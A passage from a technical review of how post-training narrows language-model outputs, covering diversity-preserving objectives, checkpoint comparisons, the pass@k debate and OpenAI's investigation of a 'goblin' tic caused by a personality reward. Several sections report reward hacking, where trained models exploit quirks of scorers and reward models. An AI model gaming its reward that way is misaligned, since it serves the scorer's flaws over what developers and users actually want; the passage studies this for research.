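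$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The policy can reduce this only by raising the probability of the stored answers, so in practice it keeps training on its own earlier outputs. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained to write database queries for the BIRD benchmark and was also tested on Spider, which uses other databases, and on six mathematics benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

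| | BIRD, single answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS divergence | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On the task used in training, the forward and reverse penalties did equally well at pass@16, and no method in the table got back to the original 75.0%. The forward KL and the JS divergence had an advantage on other tasks. In mathematics they prevented all or nearly all of the loss that GRPO caused, but on Spider they prevented only about 40% and 28% of it. The runs differ in the direction of the divergence, the rehearsal of stored correct answers, and the choice of which questions to rehearse, so any of these could explain the advantage.

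There was also a tradeoff between variety and accuracy when the rehearsal covered every question. That run had the highest pass@16 on BIRD, 76.6%, but its single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. *SAGE* (2026) states that replacing the reverse KL often destabilizes training or lowers pass@1, even when it improves pass@k. The run on all questions fits that pattern, but the JS run in the table doesn't.

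### Numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) describes MoDA, the newest of the methods, which lets a user choose between one answer and a varied set. MoDA adds an instruction such as "You are role 3" to the prompt. During training, one shared policy answers each prompt under six roles. Each answer earns a diversity bonus based on its distance from the most similar of the other five, measured by a network that turns text into vectors. The roles have no assigned personalities, so the policy has to learn how to make them differ.

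An answer gets the bonus only if its quality score reaches a threshold set for that prompt. The developers score five answers from the original model and compute

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar s).$$

MoDA also penalizes excessive length, answers in the wrong language and faulty formatting, all of which are easy ways to make outputs look different.

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B trained with MoDA gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. MoDA scored 0.482 on a vector-based measure of diversity, compared with 0.274 for DivPO, the strongest baseline, and its average accuracy on general benchmarks was 7.0 percentage points higher. The diversity comparison favours MoDA because its training bonus uses the same kind of measure. DivPO is also a fairly weak comparison, since in Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment the 8B model gave fewer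 distinct answers after DivPO training than before.

### A correct class that the scorer rejects

In all these remedies, the automated score determines which answers are protected. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects the decimal in the group of seven fractions and one decimal, giving it a reward of 0. IPS-GRPO divides 0 by 1/8 and gets 0. MARA leaves the reward at 0 because it is below the threshold. Darling multiplies 0 by the decimal's diversity score, the highest in the group, and also gets 0. With GRPO's normalization, the decimal's advantage under IPS-GRPO would be −2.65, the same as in ordinary training.

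The table gives each method's long-run share of decimals on the earlier example, in which every answer is correct and 60% are fractions, 30% percentages and 10% decimals. The shares are calculated from each method's formula, with each format treated as a single output. Two rows have no KL penalty, and the others use a β of 0.1. In the last two columns, the scorer accepts fractions and percentages 95% of the time.

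| Objective | Accepts every answer | Accepts 60% of decimals at random | Rejects all decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, reverse KL | 10% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| MARA, reverse KL | 33% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| IPS with exact scaling | 33% | 24% | 0% |
| Darling, if its classifier separates formats | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| Usual reward, forward KL on all reference outputs | 10% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

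IPS and Darling help a class that the scorer rejects only some of the time, such as decimals, because each accepted decimal gets a higher reward when decimals are rare. MARA barely helps when rejection is random, because its bonus is proportional to β and can't make up for a large gap in acceptance rates. It works much better when the scorer gives a class consistently but only slightly lower scores, because it removes score differences between outputs above the threshold.

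Only the forward KL penalty keeps a useful number of rejected decimals, because it depends on the reference model's outputs and not on the score. For the same reason, it would also keep a class of wrong answers that started at 10%. Li, Zhou and colleagues avoid this by storing only answers that the verifier marked correct, but this also removes any class that the verifier always rejects.

MoDA's threshold can do similar harm when a reward model does the scoring. Suppose the five reference answers score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5, so the threshold is 3.5. If the reward model scores answers in a dialect three points lower, a good answer worth 5 scores 2 and gets no diversity bonus, while a mediocre answer worth 4 in standard English gets the bonus.

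The scorer's false positives cause the opposite problem. If a scorer accepts a meaningless output that the reference model almost never writes, the ordinary KL-regularized optimum keeps that output rare relative to the correct answers, but MARA would make it as common as each correct answer. Remedies for narrowing can therefore make reward hacking worse, which is one reason to add penalties like MoDA's.

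Recovering a class of answers that the scorer rejects takes information beyond its scores. Corrections for noisy rewards don't supply this information because they use an average error rate, but rechecking rejected answers or drawing on the reference model can. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, sample answers from the model as it was before post-training, have the post-trained model rewrite them, and train on those that pass checks for safety and instruction following. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts with further pretraining on varied creative writing, so that the policy can sample more kinds of story when reinforcement learning begins. *Creative Priming* (2026) applies the reward only to a separate model that writes a primer for the response. The response model therefore doesn't unlearn a rejected class,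 although the primers may steer it away from that class.

The timing of a correction to the scorer also matters, because training can make a valid method too rare to sample often. If a class of answers has fallen to one in 10,000, only about one in 600 groups of 16 answers will contain an example. Correcting the scorer at that point would do little unless the developer also supplied examples. *Anchored Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper, claims that a valid method becomes mathematically unreachable once training has suppressed it. That is too strong for a standard language model, which gives every output some probability.

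### Emotional arcs and story openings

Even with a fair scorer, a method may preserve the differences it measures and lose others. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, examines emotional arc (how feelings rise and fall through a story) and opening type (how the story begins). Both narrowed even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper argues that measures based on words or text vectors miss this kind of loss.

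A bonus for distance between vectors can reward stories that a reader would find alike. Stories about a shipwreck, a bakery and a chess tournament share few words and have very different vectors, so the bonus would reward all three even if they all opened with the weather and ended in a tearful reconciliation.

The paper tentatively suggests that the policy exploits preferences hidden in the training signal, and that training then amplifies them. A separate paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), makes this plausible. It adds penalties during training for bad habits that the reward model favours. One penalty for creative writing targets stories that continue past their natural end with sentimental reflection and a poetic last line. A reward model that favours such endings would push stories on any subject towards the same emotional finish.

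The workshop paper's abstract doesn't name the methods it tested or say how large the narrowing was, so the result may not apply to the four methods or MoDA. Even if it does, a method could still be worthwhile if it narrows emotional arcs less than ordinary training does. Some narrowing may even be an improvement, if the lost openings were mostly bad ones. Findings about diversity also depend heavily on how it is measured. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* found that preference-tuned models had less varied wording and grammar than other models but produced more variety in meaning among answers that passed a quality threshold, because more of their answers passed.

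The best defense of these methods is that developers can change what each one measures. MoDA accepts other measures of distance, and IPS-GRPO could treat each emotional arc as an outcome. This would probably work for emotional arcs, but the developer has to know about a pattern before rewarding variety in it, and the policy may learn to fool the classifier that detects the pattern. One could test this defense by rewarding variety in emotional arcs and then checking a feature the reward left out, such as who narrates the story. If the range of narrators still shrank, developers would need a separate measure for every kind of variety they wanted to keep.

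## Comparisons of released models before and after post-training

Most released language models go through other training before reinforcement learning, and that training can also narrow their outputs. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning often comes last. If a developer publishes a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage, anyone can sample from the checkpoints and see after which stage the outputs became less varied.

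Early evidence pointed to reinforcement learning as the cause of narrower outputs. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on people's preferences, reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts. Checkpoints released since then suggest that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often narrows outputs more than reinforcement learning does.

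### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. One is the base model, which has had no post-training, and the other 12 were trained from it by three different routes.

The Think route starts with SFT on about 2.3 million answers that two other language models wrote with step-by-step reasoning, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct route has the same three stages, but its SFT examples come from more sources and leave out the reasoning. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The six RL-Zero models differ in the kind of task rewarded or the length of training.

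The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They measured only the final answers, with any reasoning removed. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average pairwise distance described earlier, applied to text with cosine distance. They also measured how much the wording varied and whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. A fourth measure, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different answers, from 1 if all 16 are identical to 16 if they are all unrelated.

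The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In Think, reinforcement learning mostly reversed the losses from DPO. For example, DPO caused a loss of 7 points and reinforcement learning a gain of 9 on both HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check. Correct answers on IFEval also became more varied during reinforcement learning, so the gain there didn't come only from new kinds of error.

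The Instruct figure for SFT does not measure the effect of that stage alone, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. After this second round of SFT the loss was 38%, so the round raised diversity by 24 percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider range of sources, but they acknowledge that retraining any collapsed model might have a similar effect.

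The choice of starting point can also change which stage appears responsible for the loss of diversity. DPO and reinforcement learning together removed about 45% of the diversity that remained after SFT in Instruct, but caused no net loss in Think. DPO optimizes the same KL-regularized objective as RLHF without needing a separate reward model. The 23-point loss in Instruct is therefore compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding about training on preferences, even though the final reinforcement learning stage had little effect on diversity.

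### What the average hides

Reinforcement learning did cause one large loss, on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Instruct's semantic diversity there fell from 0.141 to 0.078, which is 37% of the base model's diversity. This task accounts for more than half of Instruct's average loss from reinforcement learning.

Among correct answers alone, diversity dropped from 0.137 to 0.074, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, so removing errors can't explain the fall. Part of the drop reversed an increase from DPO, but diversity also ended below its post-SFT level of 0.105. Karouzos and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the reward concentrated probability on the most common correct strategy, which would fit the winner-takes-all effect described earlier. Think showed no such fall on GSM8K, but its diversity was already only 0.052 before reinforcement learning.

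Diversity can also fall on one measure and rise on another. On story prompts, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An LLM judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On PRISM, a set of contested questions, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity, but its answers still tended to contradict one another. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or incoherence.

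### Does the reasoning format cause the loss?

Think writes out its reasoning before answering, which might push its answers towards one conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think checkpoints skip the reasoning. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights.

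Their detailed results support this for most tasks but not for summaries. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 when it wrote without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. Diversity also more than doubled on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. But the summaries' win rate against reference summaries fell from 38.2% to 12.5% on TL;DR and from 97.8% to 49.6% on the news articles, so the extra variety may consist largely of poor summaries.

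### Reinforcement learning without earlier fine-tuning

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, and between 71% and 105% on individual tasks. This is limited evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to diversity, because on several tasks the training also changed accuracy very little, and a model that has learned little on a task is likely to answer much as it did before. On GSM8K, the base model answered 56% of questions correctly, the six RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, and Think 93%.

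The model rewarded for following instructions improved its accuracy on IFEval from 44.7% to 59.7%, while the diversity of its correct answers rose from 0.333 to 0.371. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model on a task without narrowing its answers to that task.

Of the models trained on different rewards, this one also kept the most diversity, averaging 99% of the base model's. The code-rewarded model kept 88%, and the mathematics models fell in between. Karouzos and colleagues infer that more specific rewards cause greater narrowing, but their data support this only weakly. The 99% depends heavily on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a program does, where diversity doubled. Without that task, the average is about 93%. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, the same model's diversity fell from 0.319 to 0.176, and a judge preferred its answers to the base model's only 32.8%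 of the time.

The model trained on a general mix of rewards kept about 87% of the base model's diversity, slightly less than the code model. A second code model, trained for more steps, kept 98% of the base model's diversity on Alpaca, while the first kept 56%. Each reward type had only one or two training runs, so differences between runs could explain the ranking.

### Lost errors and lost correct answers

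A fall in diversity may be an improvement if the lost answers were wrong. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers to a prompt is correct. Let $D_c$ be the average distance between two correct answers, $D_w$ between two wrong ones, and $D_x$ between a correct and a wrong one. With many samples, the distance over all answers is

$$D_a = a^2D_c + 2a(1-a)D_x + (1-a)^2D_w.$$

If half of the answers are correct, $D_c$ is 0.1, and $D_w$ and $D_x$ are both 0.3, then $D_a$ is 0.25. If training then removes every wrong answer without changing the relative frequencies of the correct ones, $D_a$ falls to 0.1, a 60% drop in measured diversity.

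Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by computing diversity once over all 16 answers and again over the correct ones.

| Task and answers included | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.154 |
| IFEval, correct | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.155 |
| MBPP, all | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.069 |
| MBPP, correct | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| GSM8K, all | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.078 |
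| GSM8K, correct | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.074 |

They describe 83.4% of the loss on IFEval as narrowing among correct answers, compared with 38% on MBPP, the set of short Python problems, but give no formula for these shares. Dividing the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers gives 91–95% on IFEval and 62–65% on MBPP for the two final models. The 38% may be the share that comes from losing wrong answers in Instruct, with the labels swapped. Either way, narrowing among correct answers accounts for more of the loss on IFEval than on MBPP, plausibly because an IFEval instruction might fix an answer's length or format but leave its content open. By their figures, less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval remains among correct answers.

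The split has two weaknesses. First, it needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, and a stronger model produces them for more of the hard prompts, so the averages for two models can cover different prompts. Second, it relies on an automated check of correctness. If the checker rejects a valid answer in an unusual format, the disappearance of that format counts as the loss of an error. The paper gives the base model's HumanEval accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another, so something in the evaluation clearly affects how its programs are classified.

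Less varied answers also make repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Much of that difference arises because Think started at 93%, which left little room to improve. A fairer comparison used algebra problems on which two models were both about 49% accurate. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero mathematics model and 7 for Think without reasoning. The researchers attribute the larger gain to the RL-Zero model's correct answers being twice as varied. But voting compares only final answers, which are the same in all correct outputs, so the gain may depend more on how varied the wrong answers are.

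### Other model families

One model family at one size is a narrow basis for a general claim. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) examined the training stages of an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, with a different measure. The researchers gave another language model several answers to a prompt and measured how hard the last answer was for it to predict from the earlier ones. Similar answers make the last one easy to predict. They multiplied this difficulty by a measure of coherence so that random text would not count as diverse.

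On 150 open-ended prompts, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. About three quarters of the drop occurred during SFT and about 2.5% during reinforcement learning. On a smaller set of 39 prompts chosen to allow varied answers, the shares were 63% and 5%. The base model received plain prompts while the later checkpoints received them in a chat format, so some of the drop at the SFT stage may come from the change of format.

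Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared released base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families at more sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked for stories and had a language model label each story's location, genre and six other attributes. The stories became more varied with size among base models, but less varied among instruction-tuned models given ordinary prompts. Asking for several different stories at once narrowed the gap between base and instruction-tuned models but did not close it.

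Released pairs like these show only the combined effect of all post-training stages. However, Springer and colleagues also ran their own SFT experiments, and found that models that fitted the fine-tuning examples more closely produced less diverse outputs, and that adding examples reduced diversity further. These experiments used no reinforcement learning, so they are good evidence that imitating a narrow dataset can narrow outputs by itself.

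### The dispute over pass@k

A separate question is whether reinforcement learning leaves a model unable to solve problems that its base model could solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that trained models did better than their base models when allowed a few attempts, but worse when both were allowed many. The paper argued that reinforcement learning selects among abilities the base model already has and does not add new ones.

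*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that allowing many attempts rewards guessing on tasks with a limited set of possible answers, such as mathematics with numeric results. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over 50 answers and one is correct, it has a 99.4% chance of giving that answer at least once in 256 attempts. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's answers are correct.

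Suppose a base model solves 60 of 100 problems half of the time and guesses the answers to the other 40 correctly 2% of the time. A trained model solves 70 problems 95% of the time and never solves the other 30. The base model's pass@256 is nearly 100% and the trained model's is 70%, but with Cover@τ at a τ of 0.1, which counts only problems solved in at least 10% of attempts, the base model covers 60 problems and the trained model covers 70. The objection that pass@k counts lucky guesses is much weaker for programs, because a lucky guess rarely passes a good set of tests. A model may also solve a problem 2% of the time through valid reasoning that it seldom uses, and Cover@τ would not show the loss of that reasoning.

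Another reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), accepts that pass@k falls but disputes what the fall means. It tracks individual problems and finds that some become solvable during training while others stop being solvable. The losses increasingly offset the gains, so pass@256 can fall even though the model has learned to solve new problems. When the researchers restricted updates to problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Updates on problems the model already solved more often could cause progressively larger declines.

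*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports the finding of a loss but locates it on prompts that the base model rarely answers correctly. A model that answers a prompt correctly only 1% of the time still has a pass@256 of about 92% on that prompt. But 92% of groups of eight sampled answers contain no correct answer to reinforce, and the model may settle on a wrong method before it samples the right one. Prompts that the base model never solves cannot show this loss.

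Training logs can show how this happens, unlike checkpoints from before and after training. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Song, Kempe and Munos trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on mathematics with GRPO. They counted the training questions that each model had solved at least once so far, then drew the same number of answers from the original model for comparison. The models being trained solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total than the originals.

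The policy also gave fewer different answers to unsolved questions. A question with no correct answers gives no reward signal, so if questions did not affect one another, the policy should have kept answering these as the original model would. Song and colleagues conclude that narrowing on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones. Because they ran no SFT or DPO between their two sets of samples, this is better evidence that reinforcement learning itself causes narrowing than a comparison of released models can provide. The answers lost on unsolved questions were all wrong by definition, but a policy that tries fewer different answers is also less likely to find the right one.

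The result also suggests why it is hard to add abilities through training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training has no successful example to learn from on the hardest problems, so it needs outside help, such as a planned sequence of tasks. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on the base model's starting ability. Reinforcement learning mainly improves selection where the model already succeeds, but may produce new behavior near the limit of what the model can do.

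The Olmo 3 results don't settle the dispute because they only go up to 16 attempts per question. With 16 attempts, every checkpoint solved between 94% and 97% of GSM8K questions, and Think and Instruct did better than the base model on geometry. Semantic diversity can evidently fall by more than half without reducing pass@16.

### Defaults and instructions

A model that stops giving a certain kind of answer in ordinary samples may still give it when asked. The comparisons above mostly use neutral prompts, so they can't distinguish a change in default behavior from a loss of ability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this distinction in controlled experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They call the first effect default collapse, in which a model rarely expresses alternatives unless told to, and the second steerability loss, in which instructions to express an alternative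 become less effective.

The researchers used questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers, one reflecting each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of six dimensions, making twelve runs per model. They used SFT on all three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4), and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

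With SFT, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass over the data. As training continued, they became less steerable, meaning that there were fewer questions on which they would take either side when instructed. With RLHF and DPO, steerability fell further when the penalty for moving away from the base model was weaker. The shift to the favoured side and the loss of steerability also appeared on topics absent from training and in free-form answers, where steerability declined later.

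Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models understood the other side but refused to take it. They described one side and asked the model which of two answers expressed it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed this test for at least one side. Further training on these recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability while mostly preserving the default.

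The RLHF runs computed the expected reward exactly over the two answer options instead of sampling answers, so default collapse can't have come from small groups of samples missing a rare answer. A one-sided reward should produce this collapse, since training scored one of two reasonable answers above the other. The researchers chose this extreme signal deliberately and do not present the runs as a model of deployed systems. The results make it important to test how models respond to instructions as well as how they answer by default, but they don't show how much steerability any released assistant has lost.

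### What observation cannot separate

Think and Instruct were trained with the same sequence of methods but on different data. The data differed in several ways, including the number of source models, the presence of reasoning and the kinds of task. Instruct also started its fine-tuning from a Think checkpoint. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines the collapse. The comparison makes this plausible but can't show which difference mattered.

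The order of the training stages also makes the methods hard to compare. In Think and Instruct, reinforcement learning came after SFT and DPO had removed about 60% of the diversity, so it had less to remove. RL-Zero started with the base model's full diversity but ended with much lower accuracy on most tasks. The results therefore don't show how much diversity a base model would lose if reinforcement learning alone brought it to Think's level of accuracy.

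The scorer's effect is the hardest to identify because a checkpoint doesn't record which answers the scorer rejected during training. If decimals have disappeared from a model's answers, the scorer may have rejected them, fractions may have replaced them even though the scorer treated both fairly, or the SFT examples may have contained none. Semantic distance doesn't help because it doesn't show which kinds of answer were lost. Automated judgments can also affect a model before reinforcement learning, as they did in Instruct, where GPT models judged some of the preference pairs used for DPO.

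More frequent checkpoints can at least show when a change occurred. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from a long prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe of its internal activations showed no clear trend. The information may still have been present even though the model used it less well. The data, method and scorer stayed the same throughout the run, so the timing of the drop can't show which of them caused it.

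An experiment could separate the effects of the training method, the data and the scorer's errors by starting several runs from one base model with the same prompts. One run would use SFT on the base model's own answers that the scorer had accepted, and another would use reinforcement learning with the same scorer. Comparing these two runs at equal accuracy would show the effect of the method. Replacing the SFT answers with a teacher model's answers would show the effect of the data, and repeating the reinforcement learning run with a corrected scorer would show the effect of the scorer's errors.

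## Case reports from deployed systems

Released checkpoints don't show which answers the scorer preferred during training, but the developer can check this if it has kept the training outputs and their rewards. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI did so to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### From a verbal tic to a reward

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

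The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. One user complained in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that the word had come up three times in four messages. OpenAI found that most mentions came from users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) asked for a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". A Nerdy response therefore had on average about 78 times as many mentions as any other response:

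$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

This doesn't identify the cause, because a prompt that asks for playful language might produce more goblins in any model. The growth between releases is more informative. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports, from OpenAI's chart, that goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. Unless the Nerdy prompt also changed between releases, it can't by itself explain a fortyfold rise.

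OpenAI suspected that its personality training was causing the creature words. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 of them positive. If the reward had no systematic preference and each dataset were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of 16 or more positives would be about 1.3%, and lower still for the same percentage of more datasets. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this because OpenAI singled out this reward after seeing the comparison. The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the preference.

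Even a small preference can strongly affect training. Suppose 2 of 16 answers mention a goblin and score 8.1, while the other 14 score 8.0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, the same as if the gap were a whole point. In real groups the answers also differ in quality, which makes the word matter less. OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm it used.

### Using the comparison on other features

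The same audit works for any feature that a program or a reader can recognise in an output:

1. Collect several outputs to each task, with the reward each one received.
2. Divide the outputs to each task into those with the feature and those without.
3. Subtract the average reward of the second group from that of the first, then average the differences over tasks.
4. Track how often the feature appears during training, both under the prompts where the reward applies and under other prompts.

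Comparing outputs for the same task matters because some tasks earn higher scores than others. Suppose goblins have no effect on a reward that is 8 for every fantasy story and 5 for every answer about tax. If goblins appear in half of the stories and 2% of the tax answers, and both kinds of task are equally common, outputs with goblins average 7.9 and outputs without them average 6.0, even though the difference within each kind of task is zero.

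Even among answers to the same task, those that mention a goblin may score higher because they are more playful in other ways, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. An auditor could test this by replacing only the creature word and scoring the answer again, as in the audits of scorers on constructed answers.

One can also repeat the comparison with a more trusted scorer. Egashira and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a perfect verifier when they calculated the conditional advantage of trigger phrases. If a feature raises the training reward but not the trusted score, the training scorer probably overvalues it. A negative difference would suggest that the training scorer undervalues the feature and that training may make it rarer.

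### Did the habit spread from the Nerdy prompt?

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the rate of goblin and gremlin mentions rose by nearly the same factor in samples with and without that prompt. For example, one rate might go from 1% to 10% and the other from 0.02% to 0.2%. This would happen if training raised a word's logit by a similar amount δ in every context, since that multiplies the word's odds by $e^{\delta}$ however rare it was.

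The increase was much less even in the released models. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose about fortyfold under the Nerdy personality but only 1.6-fold under the default one. This comparison may differ from the earlier one because it includes everything that changed between the releases, and some of those changes may have discouraged the word outside Nerdy.

OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training, which is plausible, but something else in the same run could have raised both rates. A control run without the reward's preference for creature words would settle the question. Another option is to train two copies of a model with opposite preferences and compare them, so that anything affecting both cancels out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used a related design, training two copies on documents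 that described opposite grader preferences to see whether a model's behaviour follows what it believes a grader rewards.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested the spread of goblins directly in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on answers that always mentioned a goblin. They repeated the training under 15 system prompts, including the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt. When Qwen3-4B was trained under "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Training under the Nerdy sentence kept goblins much more confined to that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between it and the others.

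The habit of mentioning goblins spread more easily from one system prompt to others when the model already had it by default. A model trained under one of three system prompts mentioned goblins in an average of only 0.4% of its answers under other prompts. If the model had first learned the habit without a system prompt, the figure was 68.0%. That first round of training had already brought it to 46.4%, so the second round added about 22 points instead of 0.4.

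These models learned by imitation, from examples that all contained the word, so the percentages can't be applied to reinforcement learning that only slightly favors it. The experiment does suggest a way to limit the spread. When Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty for changes to the answers Qwen3-4B gave with no system prompt, mentions outside the training prompt fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the model kept using the word under the training prompt. A similar penalty during reinforcement learning on code kept reward hacking at or below 0.2%.

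### The loop through fine-tuning data

OpenAI proposes a second route, through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain creature words. The policy writes these words more often, and developers reuse some of its outputs as fine-tuning examples. A model trained on these examples imitates every word, including words unrelated to why the developers kept the examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin".

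Reused examples could carry a habit from one prompt to another. Suppose 2.5% of the examples come from a Nerdy model and a fifth of these mention goblins, while only 0.1% of the others do. If the developers remove the system prompts and mix the examples, about 0.6% of them mention goblins, six times the old default. Imitation alone would keep the rate near 0.6%. The rate would keep rising only if a reward or the selection of examples favoured the word again in the next round.

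OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data containing them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. The rise is consistent with both the proposed loop and direct transfer from the reward.

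For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The list came from the investigators, who had found several more tic words but judged most uses of "frog" legitimate. This kind of fix can itself narrow outputs somewhat, since a filter that removes every example containing "pigeon" also removes good answers about pigeons.

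The goblin case is good evidence that a scorer's preference can change the language of a deployed model, and reasonable evidence that the change can reach prompts where the reward didn't apply. The first conclusion also fits the earlier experiments with biases planted in LLM judges, including the bias towards certain words in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But the case is not evidence of narrowing, because OpenAI counted creature words and did not report which other metaphors, if any, became rarer. If the model started using goblins and its other metaphors stayed the same, its range widened slightly.

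### GPT-4o and the sum of several rewards

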